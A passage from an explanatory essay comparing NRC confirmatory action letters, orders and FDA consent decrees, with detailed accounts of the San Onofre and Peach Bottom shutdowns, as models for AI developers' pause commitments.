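# Negotiated halts: confirmatory action letters, consent decrees and voluntary groundings as models for AI pauses

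## What it means for a halt to be agreed

In the regulation of dangerous activities, a halt is a stop made for safety reasons that leaves open whether and when the activity will resume. A government can order a halt, an operator can agree to one with its regulator, or an operator can decide to stop on its own. These differences matter most when the operator changes its mind, as two American nuclear plants illustrate.

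Operators at the San Onofre nuclear plant in southern California shut down the Unit 3 reactor on January 31, 2012, after signs of a leak in a steam generator tube. Unit 2 was already down for refueling. On March 23, Southern California Edison, which ran the plant, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) what it would do before restarting either reactor, in a letter by Peter Dietrich titled *Steam Generator Return-to-Service Action Plan* (2012). After a phone call, the NRC replied on March 27 with its *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012), which lists the company's commitments and confirms that neither reactor would begin its return to power until the agency had reviewed the work and given written permission. The NRC did not issue an order, but it reserved the right to issue one later.

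The case of Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, was different. On March 24, 1987, the NRC received information that control room operators were sleeping on duty. One week later it ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours (Unit 2 was already down for refueling). According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, and managers at several levels either knew and condoned it or should have known. The order took effect when issued, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, and the company had to produce a detailed plan before it could ask to restart. The NRC's commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order in April 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

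To an outsider the two halts look much the same, because in both the reactors are idle and the company needs the regulator's permission. Journalists took them for the same thing, and public accounts from about the same time described the San Onofre halt as an order, an agreement and the company's own choice. ABC7's headline, *NRC orders San Onofre nuclear units to remain shut down*, called the letter an order. In its press release, the NRC (2012) wrote of actions that company officials "have agreed to take". A company spokeswoman quoted by KPBS described something closer to a private decision, saying Edison had been committed "from the beginning" to keeping the reactors off until "we are satisfied it is safe".

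Edison's halt was legally an agreement. If Edison had restarted a reactor in breach of the letter, breaking its promise would not in itself have been a punishable violation, and the NRC would have had to respond with an order or some other step. Philadelphia Electric, by contrast, would have violated a binding order by restarting Peach Bottom.

### Three agencies and what each can order

The NRC licenses civilian reactors and the use of radioactive materials. It usually enforces its rules through notices of violation and fines, but it can also issue orders to modify, suspend or revoke a license, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). An order can take effect immediately, before any hearing, if public health or safety requires it or the violation is willful. The federal rule on such orders, eCFR's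 *§ 2.202 Orders*, bars the official presiding over a challenge from suspending that immediate effect while the challenge is pending.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food, medicines and medical devices, and its power to order a halt by itself is patchier. It can order a food recall or suspend a food facility's registration, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), the research arm of Congress. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported in 2017 that the FDA could order recalls of devices and vaccines but not of prescription or over-the-counter drugs. The agency has since gained that power over controlled substances, and a bill now before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 7980* (2026), would extend it to all drugs. To make an unwilling drug manufacturer stop production, the FDA ordinarily needs an injunction, a court order to stop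 or prevent a violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2014) explains that the FDA has no litigating authority of its own and depends on the Department of Justice to go to court.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and the airlines that fly them. Its characteristic tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding rule that requires work on an aircraft type or forbids flying it until the work is done. A directive applies to every American operator of that type, regardless of the operator's safety record.

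### Terms

An *order* is a legally binding command from an agency or a court, and breaching it is itself punishable. In a *negotiated* or *agreed halt*, the operator accepts the terms. In a *voluntary halt*, the operator decides to stop on its own, without an agreement with a regulator.

A halt can change from one kind to another without anything changing on site. For the first eight weeks after the leak, San Onofre was shut down with no agreement in place, so by the company's account the halt was voluntary. The letter of March 27 made it a negotiated halt.

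The letter did change the *release condition*, meaning what must be shown, and to whom, before the activity may resume. In the spokeswoman's version, the reactors could restart once the company was satisfied that they were safe. Under the letter, Edison had to find out why the tubes were wearing, set a schedule of inspections or operating limits, and give the NRC its grounds for believing that the reactors would run safely. The NRC would then decide whether it agreed.

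*Backstop power* is a regulator's legal power to order the halt if the operator refuses or breaks its promise. It can shape an agreement even if the regulator never uses it. In the October 2024 text of its Enforcement Manual, the NRC tells its staff to use confirmatory action letters only for problems so serious that staff "would likely proceed to issue an order" if the company refused. A company that receives a draft letter can therefore guess that refusing would probably lead to an order.

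### Four questions to ask of any halt

Most halts that are described in the same everyday terms can be distinguished by who decided to stop, what binds the operator to stay stopped, who may lift the halt, and who else may object.

It can be hard to tell who decided on a halt, because a regulator can ask in a way that leaves the company little room to decline. Under the NRC's manual, a confirmatory action letter may take some negotiation, but the licensee must agree to it. Staff should issue an order instead if the company will not agree, if its integrity is in question, if it may not keep its word, or if a letter will not achieve the result. The Peach Bottom order predates this guidance by decades but fits it well. *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) states that the NRC issued the order because it no longer had reasonable assurance of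 safe operation. Plant and corporate managers had failed to identify and correct what was going on, so a promise from them would have been worth little. If staff follow the guidance, the companies that sign letters are the ones the agency already trusts, so their record of keeping promises is weaker evidence of what distrusted companies would do.

The consequences of breaking an agreed halt range from contempt of court to embarrassment. A confirmatory action letter is near the weak end of that range. Its commitments are not legally binding, but the company must tell the NRC if it understands them differently, if it cannot meet the schedule and when it has finished. Failure to make those reports is a violation like any other.

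Lifting a halt can involve two separate decisions, one to let work resume and another to end the legal instrument. The Peach Bottom order ended with a vote of the commissioners. A confirmatory action letter is much less formal, and the manual lets a plant restart on a spoken notice, before the written one. Under an FDA consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own order, different bodies usually make the two decisions. *Deconstructing the Consent Decree*, by Weinman, Oyster and Band, explains that a firm can typically resume once the FDA notifies it that it appears to be in compliance, but the decree stays in force until a court dissolves it.

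A halt agreed between an operator and a regulator can also affect others, such as neighbors of a plant, employees or a state government. An NRC order gives anyone it may adversely affect twenty days to request a hearing. After the Peach Bottom order, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania petitioned for public hearings on the plant's safety problems and on the license changes then under discussion. A confirmatory action letter gives no such opportunity. The NRC treats this as a limit on the letters, and its manual forbids staff to use one to remove an individual from licensed work, partly because the person affected must have the chance of a hearing. The operator and regulator can settle quickly because no one else takes part, but an outsider who thinks the terms are too lenient has little to appeal.

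The table applies the questions to five instruments. One is the confirmatory order, an NRC order whose terms the operator has agreed to. Another is the pause commitment, an AI developer's published promise to stop or delay training or deployment under stated conditions.

| Instrument | Who decided to stop | What binds the operator | Who may lift the halt | Who else may object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
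| Confirmatory action letter | Operator, in agreement with the NRC | Reporting duties only; the NRC can follow with an order | The NRC, where the letter requires its approval | No hearing comes with the letter |
| Confirmatory order | Operator and NRC together | Law, as with any NRC order | The NRC | Others adversely affected may request a hearing |
| Consent decree | Firm and government, with a judge's approval | Court order; breach is contempt | The FDA allows work to resume; a court ends the decree | The judge may refuse approval; private parties cannot sue to enforce the Act |
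| Voluntary grounding | Airline, often on the manufacturer's advice | Nothing, unless the FAA adds a directive | The airline | No formal route |
| Pause commitment | AI developer | Its published word, and any law that holds it to that word | The developer, unless it has given someone else a say | No formal route in the promise itself |

### Agreed and binding are separate properties

Whether a company agreed to a halt is a separate question from whether the halt binds it. Suppose a company promises to keep a reactor shut until the NRC approves a restart. If the promise is in a confirmatory action letter, the company has agreed but is mostly not bound. The NRC can then write the same commitment, even in the same words, into a confirmatory order. The company consents and signs a waiver of its right to a hearing. Under the federal rule, the order has the same force as one issued after a contested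 hearing, so a breach becomes punishable. If the company refuses both, the NRC can keep the reactor shut on the same terms with an ordinary order, which binds the company without its agreement.

The NRC has recently revised the documents behind this scheme but kept the distinction between voluntary letters and binding orders. A Federal Register notice from the NRC (2026) announced a new Enforcement Policy in February. In July, the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) removed the manual's references to the definition of a confirmatory action letter because the policy now contains an updated definition. The inspection procedure in force since April, the NRC's *Follow-up on Traditional Enforcement Actions* (2026), still describes the letter as confirming a "voluntary agreement" and the requirements of an order as legally binding.

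The consent decree is the harder case because it is fully agreed and fully binding, yet the firm can appear to have had little choice. Weinman and her co-authors call it a pre-negotiated injunction, many of whose terms the FDA will not negotiate. If the firm declines to sign, the government ordinarily files its complaint and asks the court to impose the injunction anyway. The firm therefore consents as a defendant accepts a plea bargain. By signing, it avoids litigation over the terms, and it can usually negotiate which sites and products the decree covers. But its signature is poor evidence that it would have stopped on its own. "Agreed" therefore has to mean only that the operator accepted the terms, whatever its reasons.

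Consent decrees also make it harder to separate agreed halts from imposed ones, because the firm may have consented years before the halt. They include a letter shutdown clause, which lets the FDA order the firm to cease operations by letter, without returning to court. The firm must comply even if it strongly objects to that particular shutdown. The NRC's letter at San Onofre also rested on an agreement and kept a facility closed, but a utility that ignores such a letter breaks a promise, while a firm that ignores the FDA's breaches a court order.

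### The thesis about AI

The argument for applying these instruments to AI has two steps. The first is that most real halts of dangerous activities are agreed, because operators usually stop after accepting that they should, and formal orders are the exception. The second is that agreed halts are therefore a sound model for AI, and developers' promises to pause training or deployment could achieve much of what people tend to expect from government commands.

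The first step is a claim about frequency, and its truth depends partly on whether voluntary halts count as agreed. The second step, read modestly, means that AI developers and a regulator with backstop power could settle most halts between them, as Edison and the NRC did. Read boldly, it means that a developer's own interest in safety, its reputation and its fear of liability would be enough to make it stop and stay stopped, even if nobody could order it to.

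## Confirmatory action letters and the San Onofre shutdown

On the modest reading of the thesis about AI, developers and a regulator could settle most halts between themselves, as Edison and the NRC did. The appeal of this arrangement depends on what a confirmatory action letter obliges a company to do and who has a say before the halt ends. The San Onofre letter led to a year and a half of litigation over whether the public had a right to be heard, which the NRC ended without deciding the question.

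### When the NRC writes a letter

Confirmatory action letters date back to 1974, when federal nuclear regulators began sending "immediate action letters" to confirm what a company had agreed to do. Some recorded a company's agreement to stop operating until it had evaluated and corrected a problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the present name in 1982, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Use of Confirmatory Action Letters* (2012), which counted about 195 letters between 2000 and April 2011. Besides power plants, recipients have included a medical licensee with a broken lock and no radiation safety officer, and a real estate company that had no license but had tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in one of its buildings.

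The October 2024 text of the NRC's Enforcement Manual still appears to be current on confirmatory action letters. The NRC's notice of the December 2025 revision lists no change to the rules on these letters, and its July 2026 notice lists only the definition change already mentioned.

NRC staff may issue a confirmatory action letter only to remove significant concerns about health and safety, the environment or safeguards (the protection of nuclear material), and only if they have a sound technical or regulatory basis for the actions they want. The problem must also be serious enough to justify an order, so the letters suit a narrow set of cases in which the NRC trusts the company to act without one.

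The manual's examples of what a company may promise include suspending its licensed activities for a time and not resuming them without the NRC's approval. A company that promises only to stop can still restart when it sees fit, so the second promise gives the regulator a say in the conditions for restarting.

Staff should consider an order instead of a letter when they need a legally binding requirement, or in the cases of refusal or distrust described earlier. An order takes more work inside the agency because the regional office, the responsible headquarters office, the general counsel and the Office of Enforcement must coordinate on it. For a letter, staff must consult the Office of Enforcement but do not need its consent, and they bring in lawyers as needed. If the letter concerns an operating reactor, the head of the NRC's reactor office must also agree to it. The regional administrator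 signs letters from a region, and the director of the responsible office signs those from headquarters.

The manual lists eleven elements for a letter. Staff should set out:

- the problem, and how and when it came to light;
- the conversation in which the company agreed to act, with its date, the names and positions of the main participants, and whether they met or spoke by telephone;
- the agreed actions, with completion dates where appropriate;
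- the company's reporting duties, which include writing to the NRC before it departs from any commitment;
- the NRC's freedom to issue an order later or to punish any violation that lay behind the problem;
- a warning that broken commitments may lead to an order, if they show that the NRC cannot rely on the company;
- notice that the letter and any reply will be public;
- the regulation that entitles the NRC to demand the written replies.

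These elements do not include the company's signature. A company that thinks the letter misstates its promise must write back; otherwise the NRC's version stands.

Before closing a letter, staff decide case by case whether they need an inspection to confirm the work. Every office that helped develop the letter must review the company's submissions and agree that the letter can be closed. The issuing office then closes it in writing, though a spoken notice may already have allowed the plant to restart.

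### What binds the company

Only the reporting duties in a confirmatory action letter are legally binding. Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC require written statements from a company at any time while its license lasts, so that the agency can decide whether to modify or revoke the license. Nothing in the Act makes the company's other promises binding just because they are in the letter.

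This can produce an odd result. Suppose a company has promised to keep a reactor shut until the NRC approves a restart, and restarting would not otherwise violate its license. If the company restarts early without telling anyone, it breaks the law by failing to report, but if it writes to the NRC about its plan before restarting, it breaks only its promise.

The NRC can respond in three ways when a company breaks a commitment. The mildest is a notice of deviation, a written notice that the company has not met a commitment that was not legally binding. Staff usually attach it to an inspection report. They describe the commitment and how the company fell short, and ask for the reasons, the corrective steps and a completion date.

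A demand for information is a more serious step, which staff take when the broken promise makes them doubt they can rely on the company to protect the public. The company must answer under oath or affirmation, normally within twenty days. If it does not, the NRC will consider an order to modify, suspend or revoke its license.

The third response is an order that turns the letter's commitments into requirements, and it is the only response that compels the company to stop again. The NRC can make an order effective immediately, so a binding halt could quickly follow a broken commitment, provided the agency notices the breach and is willing to act.

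After issuing a letter, the NRC can still take enforcement action over the original violation, and under the manual, staff should make clear that a letter is not a routine substitute for compliance. But if a violation continues after the letter, the NRC will not normally take further action over it as long as the company has taken the compensating steps that the agency accepted.

### The confirmatory order

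A confirmatory order makes the same promises binding, so the NRC could penalize a company for an early restart without first issuing another order. The agency classes letters as administrative actions and confirmatory orders as escalated enforcement, its category for more serious cases. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists three confirmatory orders among 73 escalated actions, most of which were notices of violation without a fine.

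Outsiders can still request a hearing on an order when the company has waived its own right to one. This helps a worker whom the order bars from the job more than it helps a neighbor who thinks the order is too lenient, because the neighbor would have to explain how the order, rather than the reactor, causes harm.

### San Onofre from the leak to the letter

The fullest account of the San Onofre case is the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), a ruling by three administrative judges who hear disputes within the NRC. The problem was in the plant's steam generators. In each, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin U-shaped tubes and boils the clean water around them into steam for the turbine. The tube walls are part of the barrier that contains radioactive material.

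Edison had installed new Mitsubishi Heavy Industries steam generators in both units. Unit 2 returned to full power with them in May 2010 and Unit 3 in March 2011. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, 377 more than the old model, and a different kind of tube support. Edison nevertheless judged the new generators to be a like-for-like replacement, which meant that under NRC rules it did not need a license amendment for the design change.

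On January 31, 2012, radiation alarms sounded at Unit 3. Operators diagnosed a tube leak of about 82 gallons a day and shut the reactor down, as plant procedures required. Unit 2 had been down since January 9 for refueling and inspection. Both reactors were therefore already shut down when the NRC wrote its letter eight weeks after the leak.

The early weeks of the halt were also less voluntary than the company's account suggests. In *NRC Staff's Answer to Petition to Intervene and Request for Hearing*, the NRC staff's lawyers, Roth, Kanatas and Woodall (2012), pointed out that San Onofre's license already required a reactor with unsound tubes to leave power operation within six hours and reach cold shutdown within 36. To resume, Edison had to plug the affected tubes and verify that the rest would hold until the next inspection. The license left that verification to Edison, but the letter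 also required the NRC's review and permission.

Inspections showed why the agency wanted a say. In each of Unit 3's two generators, more than 150 tubes had rubbed against their neighbors, and more than 100 had lost at least 35 percent of their wall thickness, the point at which a tube must come out of service. Eight tubes failed pressure tests in March. Edison traced the wear to fluid elastic instability, in which fast-flowing steam makes tubes vibrate more and more widely until they strike each other. The instability at San Onofre acted along the plane of the U-bend, a direction in which nobody had observed it before in generators of this type. Unit 2 had such wear on only one pair of tubes, but its generators had the same design.

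NRC staff telephoned Edison on March 26, three days after the company sent its action plan, to confirm its commitments. Elmo Collins, the head of the NRC's western region, signed the letter the next day. This sequence closely follows the manual, but Collins set a stricter release condition than the manual requires by promising that permission to restart would come in writing. The NRC also announced the letter in a press release, which it does not routinely do.

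### The proposal to run at 70 percent power

On October 3, 2012, Edison asked for permission to restart Unit 2. It had plugged about 3 percent of the tubes in each generator, including the worn pair and others in the region where Unit 3's tubes had failed. It proposed to run the reactor at no more than 70 percent power and to shut it down for another inspection within 150 days of operation.

The reasoning was that steam is wetter at lower power, and liquid around a tube damps its vibration better than vapor does. Edison calculated that San Onofre's generators had drier steam at full power than those at plants that had not had the problem, but fell within the same range as those plants at 70 percent. By the following spring, NRC staff had sent the company more than 70 requests for more information. In March 2013 Edison reported that it could guarantee the soundness of Unit 2's tubes at full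 power for only eleven more months, whereas the old generators had lasted about 28 years.

Under the edition of the manual then in force, a letter was suitable for covering the interval before an order, but at San Onofre the letter governed the entire review. It remained open for sixteen months, and the reactors stayed off throughout. The staff never decided whether Unit 2 could restart, because Edison told them on June 7, 2013, that it would retire both reactors. The NRC closed the letter on August 1, after Edison had removed the fuel. Edison kept its promise to wait for permission, although nobody can tell what it would have done if the NRC had refused.

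### Friends of the Earth's argument

The environmental group Friends of the Earth asked the NRC for a hearing on June 18, 2012, less than three months after the letter. Its petition rested largely on the claim that Edison should have obtained a license amendment before it installed the new generators. Edison's proposal to run at 70 percent gave the group a more precise argument, which its lawyers, Ayres, Olson and Gladd (2013), in *Reply Brief of Petitioner Friends of the Earth*, developed the following February. It can be set out in steps:

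1. Under section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interest may be affected by a proceeding to amend a license can request a hearing.
2. Whether the NRC is amending a license depends on the substance of what it does, whatever name it uses.
3. The NRC amends a license, in substance, when it allows a company to operate in a way that the existing license does not permit.
4. San Onofre's license required the steam generator tubes to stay sound over the full range of normal operating conditions, which extends to full power.
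5. Edison had shown, at most, that Unit 2's tubes would stay sound at up to 70 percent power.
6. Edison therefore could not restart Unit 2 under its plan unless the NRC changed either the requirement for the tubes or the definition of full power, and both were terms of the license.
7. Edison was seeking permission for that restart through the process that the confirmatory action letter had begun.
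8. That process was therefore a proceeding to amend the license in all but name, and the public had a right to request a hearing.

Ayres and colleagues based their argument on what Edison had asked for in response to the letter of March 27. They accepted that the NRC could use confirmatory action letters for enforcement, and they did not claim that this letter changed the license by itself. Their argument therefore does not imply that every such letter amends a license.

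The principle that substance matters more than labels came from *Citizens Awareness Network v. NRC* (1995), in which a federal appeals court found that the NRC had in effect amended a license when it let a company dismantle major parts of a plant. The test of whether an approval gives a company greater operating authority came from the NRC's own earlier decisions. The two sides therefore had the most room to disagree over the facts about San Onofre.

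### How Edison and the NRC staff replied

In their first answer, Roth and colleagues argued that there was no proceeding in which to hold a hearing. The letter, they said, was not an order and gave Edison no authority beyond its existing license. Courts had repeatedly held that permission to restart does not amend a license. One such case concerned the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, and another concerned a plant that restarted after 47 modifications ordered by the NRC. Ayres and colleagues replied that those plants could operate within their existing licenses once they reopened, but San Onofre could not.

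Edison argued that it did not need new authority because its license allowed it to run Unit 2 at any level up to full power. It regarded 70 percent as an "administrative" limit that it had chosen out of caution. Friends of the Earth replied that the limit would be unnecessary if the tubes were sound at full power. When one of the judges, Gary Arnold, asked Edison's lawyer at a conference in December 2012 whether the company would feel confident at 99 percent power, the lawyer answered, "I do not say that."

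The central question in the case is whether the license required the tubes to be sound at any power Edison was licensed to use, or only at the power it meant to use. Edison could comply by limiting itself to 70 percent power only under the second reading. The wording, "the full range of normal operating conditions," favors the first, which supports Friends of the Earth. The NRC's own staff had also asked Edison to explain how it met the requirement up to full licensed power, and the agency's chief inspector at the plant told a San Diego newspaper that the company had to comply with the words of the specification.

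The staff also argued that Friends of the Earth had raised its challenge at the wrong time and through the wrong procedure. The NRC had offered a hearing in 2008 on related changes to the license, and nobody had requested one. Anyone who thought Edison had wrongly installed the generators without an amendment could petition the NRC to act under section 2.206 of its rules. The Commission, the body of up to five members that heads the agency, had defended such petitions in 2005, noting that 16 of 26 decisions that decade had granted at least part of what the petitioner wanted. But a petition only asks the agency to open a proceeding, and filing one does not give the petitioner a right to a hearing.

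By early 2013, the staff and Edison were urging the judges to look only at the text of the March letter. The staff added that if the restart required an amendment, they would handle it separately. Edison warned that a ruling for Friends of the Earth might discourage other companies from agreeing to such letters and deprive the NRC of a useful tool.

### The licensing board's ruling

The Commission had referred the question to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board in November 2012, and the board ruled for Friends of the Earth on May 13, 2013. It agreed with the staff that the letter alone, an "austere four-page document," did not amend anything. But the Commission had also asked about the process for resolving the issues in the letter, and the board held that this process included Edison's request to restart. The board also declined to wait for the staff's decision, because a right to request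 a hearing would mean little once the NRC had approved the restart.

The board gave three independent reasons why the restart would require an amendment. One was that Edison could not meet the requirement that tubes stay sound up to full power. Another was that the safety analysis underlying the license assumed that the generators' design ruled out this kind of vibration. Unit 3 had shown that assumption to be false for the new generators, so running Unit 2 with generators of the same design would take it outside its license.

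The remaining reason was that Edison was in effect proposing an experiment. Edison would run the reactor at 70 percent for a period short enough that the tubes would probably survive even if its calculations were wrong, then inspect every tube and compare the wear with its predictions. NRC rules require an amendment before a company runs certain tests that its safety analysis does not describe, and the board found that this was one of them.

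The board's argument about full power is the most persuasive because it follows from the wording of the license. Edison had moved toward conceding it in early April, when it requested an amendment that would apply the tube requirement only up to 70 percent power and cap Unit 2 at that level until its next refueling. The board's argument about the safety analysis is harder to limit to this case. Accidents and equipment failures often reveal something that a safety analysis missed, and if every such discovery put a plant outside its license, many restarts after a confirmatory action letter could require an amendment.

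The board rejected Edison's warning about discouraging other companies. It considered the case highly unusual and noted that its rulings are not binding in later cases unless the Commission has reviewed them. The warning might be stronger if the Commission had adopted the board's reasoning, because a company asked to agree to a halt would then have to consider whether outsiders could delay its restart.

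The board found that its ruling had already given Friends of the Earth what it had asked for, and closed the case without ordering a hearing or deciding whether the group met the NRC's strict requirements for taking part in one. Four days later, *Statement of NRC Chairman Allison M. Macfarlane* (Macfarlane, 2013) listed what the agency still had to finish before it could decide on a restart: the inspections connected with the letter, the technical review of the tubes, and the review of Edison's amendment request, which was by then proceeding alongside the letter.

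### The Commission vacates the ruling

The deadline for appeals was June 7, 2013, the day Edison announced the closure. The staff did not appeal, but they asked the Commission to vacate the board's decision (cancel its legal effect) because a restart was no longer at issue. Friends of the Earth objected that the same legal question could arise at another plant, and New York and Vermont submitted a brief supporting the group.

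The Commission granted the staff's request on December 5. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013) explains that the agency customarily vacates a board decision when the case becomes moot before the decision can be reviewed. The Commission accepted that the question might come up again, but considered it too general and speculative to resolve without a live dispute. It said it took no position on the board's ruling. Future litigants may still cite the ruling in their arguments, and later boards may or may not find it persuasive.

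Chairman Allison Macfarlane agreed that precedent required vacating the decision but wrote separately to question the custom. She worried that vacating it would look like a rejection of the board's reasoning, though nobody had reviewed its merits. She was unpersuaded by the staff's claims that the ruling would cause confusion or would harm later decisions about confirmatory action letters. She thought anyone who asks the Commission to vacate a decision should have to properly explain why.

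### What outsiders can still do

The Commission has therefore left open whether approving a restart under a confirmatory action letter can amount to a license amendment, and whether an outsider can have a judge decide that question before the reactor restarts. Such a ruling will often come too late. Friends of the Earth waited almost eleven months for its ruling, which came in time only because the staff's technical review was taking even longer. In a halt of a few weeks, the plant would restart before a board could rule.

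The manual's 2010 rules for closing letters, which the board quoted in full, did not mention license amendments. The October 2024 text states that letters, and the actions required to close them, "are not license amendments and should not be treated as such." This is essentially the position the staff had argued unsuccessfully before the board. However, the next sentence requires staff to handle anything that does constitute an amendment separately, through the ordinary amendment process, in which the public can request a hearing.

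If the San Onofre case arose again, staff who followed the manual would agree with the board that Edison could not change its license through a letter. They would disagree about who decides whether the license needs to change. Under the manual, the company and the staff decide, and an outsider who thinks they are wrong can only petition the agency, whereas the board's approach would let the outsider take the question to a judge. The manual cannot settle which approach is legally correct. The NRC's *Enforcement Guidance* (2025) describes the manual as an internal document for staff, and the right to a hearing comes from an act of Congress.

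### The objection that agreed halts shut out the public

Beyond the technical dispute, Ayres and colleagues protested that the staff and Edison wanted to settle the matter between themselves "outside the public eye," even though more than eight million people lived within fifty miles of San Onofre. They also saw a perverse incentive for companies not to seek amendments when they should. If something then went wrong, the company and the staff would negotiate the consequences without the hearing that an amendment would have brought.

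The complaint about secrecy is overstated, since the letter and much of the later correspondence were public. Outsiders could read what Edison had promised but had no way to contest it, because the Commission had turned down Friends of the Earth's request for a discretionary hearing and the staff denied that the group had a right to any other kind.

This matters less when a plant shuts down than when it seeks to restart. Friends of the Earth did not object to the shutdown, and a hearing on whether to stop would only have delayed a step that protected the neighbors. The NRC could write its letter four days after receiving Edison's plan partly because it had nobody else to consult. The company's interests conflict with the public's later, when the company wants to restart and the public bears part of the risk if the regulator is too easily satisfied.

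Without the letter, Edison could have restarted once it had satisfied itself that the tubes met the terms of its license, so the letter gave the neighbors an independent check. It gave them much less than a formal license amendment would have. A regulator can combine the two by agreeing quickly to the halt, then allowing challenges to the restart decision if the company wants to operate on new terms. At San Onofre, the chance to challenge the restart came in April 2013, when Edison applied for its amendment, nearly ten months after Friends of the Earth had asked for a hearing. Edison withdrew the application when it decided to close the plant.

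## FDA consent decrees

The NRC could have ordered San Onofre's reactors to stay shut but chose to write a letter instead. The FDA ordinarily needs a court order to halt a drug manufacturer's operations. Under 21 U.S.C. 332, federal district courts can issue injunctions against violations of the food and drug laws. Most cases seeking these injunctions end in a consent decree.

Besides halting production, a firm that signs an FDA consent decree typically lets the agency decide when it may reopen, shut it down again by letter, and charge it for inspections. The decree thus gives the FDA stronger powers over that firm than Congress has given the agency over drug manufacturers in general.

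### From inspection to court order

A case usually begins with an inspection. Investigators list the problems they find on Form 483, and if the firm does not correct them, the agency can send a warning letter, call a meeting or inspect again. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) tells staff that the law does not require the agency to give a warning before it sues, but that a record of ignored warnings strengthens the case. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2008) gave a more practical reason for warning firms first: government lawyers were often reluctant to file for an injunction until they believed the agency had exhausted its other options.

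Under the 2021 manual, staff should choose an injunction when seizing the goods is impractical and either a definite health hazard calls for immediate action or a firm holds large amounts of unlawful product and will not recall it properly. They should also choose one for long-standing violations that have not yet hurt anyone but that milder methods have failed to correct. An injunction can stop the firm from making or shipping more product, while a seizure removes only particular lots.

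If staff approve the case, the FDA's chief counsel drafts a complaint and a proposed decree. The agency's scientific centers check the technical terms, and the case then goes to the Justice Department. Weinman and colleagues explain that the government generally shows the firm the proposed decree before it sues. If the firm signs, the government files the complaint and the decree together.

When a firm settles before the government sues, a judge can approve the decree very quickly. The government sued Downing Labs, a Dallas pharmacy that mixed its own drugs, on January 4, 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *District Court Enters Permanent Injunction to Prevent Dallas Compounding Pharmacy*. The judge signed the 26-page decree four days later, so he probably relied heavily on the parties' agreement. Other firms settle only after they are sued. The government sued Med-Pharmex, a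 California maker of animal drugs, in 2020, and the company's settlement became the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2021) in November 2021.

A firm that refuses to sign a consent decree can go to trial, where the government must show that its allegations are more likely true than not. According to the 2008 manual, the government does not have to prove irreparable harm, as private parties seeking an injunction ordinarily must. Weinman and colleagues found 93 cases from 2013 to late 2020, and the government had obtained an injunction in 86 of them.

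With odds like these, the FDA has little reason to compromise. The firm can usually bargain over which sites and products the decree covers, which executives it names, the rate of damages for a breach and whether those damages are capped. Michael Taylor, then an FDA attorney, wrote in 1978 that a consent decree had to incorporate "essentially the Agency's terms." But the firm can settle without admitting anything, as Downing Labs and Med-Pharmex did, which is valuable if it expects lawsuits from customers.

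Negotiation is a poor way to stop an immediate danger. The government can instead ask the court for a temporary restraining order, which lasts a few weeks at most, or a preliminary injunction, which holds while the case continues. The 2021 manual says the agency's latest evidence should generally be no more than 30 days old when the government requests a restraining order and no more than 60 days old when it requests a preliminary injunction. These guidelines allow weeks for preparing a case, so even the FDA's fastest route through the courts can take that long.

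### The ban and the conditions for lifting it

The Downing Labs decree, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2016), is a good example of how the clauses fit together. FDA inspectors had listed problems at the plant in April 2013, July 2014 and October 2015. The decree barred the company from making, holding or distributing any drugs for human use there "unless and until" it had completed a series of steps:

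1. The company hires a manufacturing expert at its own expense. The expert may have no other financial or personal ties to the company, its officers or their families.
2. The FDA approves the expert's plan of work.
3. The expert inspects the plant and reviews every problem from the three earlier inspections.
4. The expert certifies in writing that the company has corrected the problems and that the plant complies with the rules.
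5. The company reports to the FDA on what it has done.
6. The FDA carries out its own inspection, starting no later than 45 days after the company says it has finished.
7. The FDA tells the company in writing that it appears to be in compliance.

The company could not treat the FDA's silence as permission, however long it lasted.

The company chooses and pays the expert, which is an obvious weakness. Under its manual, the FDA does not approve or reject the choice, but it can refuse to accept the expert's report if the work is inadequate or if it discovers a conflict of interest. The protection therefore comes mainly from the FDA's own inspection, which follows the expert's work so that government inspectors do not have to find every fault themselves.

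A firm that has done everything asked of it also needs protection from a slow regulator, which can keep it closed by doing nothing. The Downing Labs decree set a deadline for starting the FDA's inspection but none for finishing it, and the agency had only to report the results "on an expedited basis." The Med-Pharmex decree protected the firm better. It gave the FDA 45 business days to respond to the expert's report and required the agency to identify any deficiencies in writing if it found the report inadequate. Abbott's 2022 decree also set terms for restarting its infant formula plant in Michigan.

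Supervision continues after a plant reopens. Downing Labs had to hire an independent auditor to inspect it every four months for a year and every six months for four more years. The auditor had to send each report to the company and the FDA at the same time, so the company could not see it first and ask for changes. The company had 30 days to correct any problem, or ten business days to propose a longer schedule. At Med-Pharmex, the FDA could extend the five years of audits by two years if an audit report contained a single deviation.

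In the 1940s, FDA officials avoided injunctions partly because their staff had to monitor compliance constantly. Modern decrees move much of that work to experts and auditors whom the firm pays, and the firm reimburses the agency for the rest. Downing Labs agreed to pay $89.35 for each hour of an FDA inspector's time and $107.09 for each hour of analysis or review.

### Closing the firm again by letter

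The letter shutdown clause matters most once a firm has reopened. Under the Downing Labs decree, the FDA could order the company to stop all operations if it concluded from an inspection, a sample, an audit report "or any other information" that the company had broken the decree or the law, or needed to make further corrections to comply. The agency could also order a recall, which the company had to begin within 24 hours.

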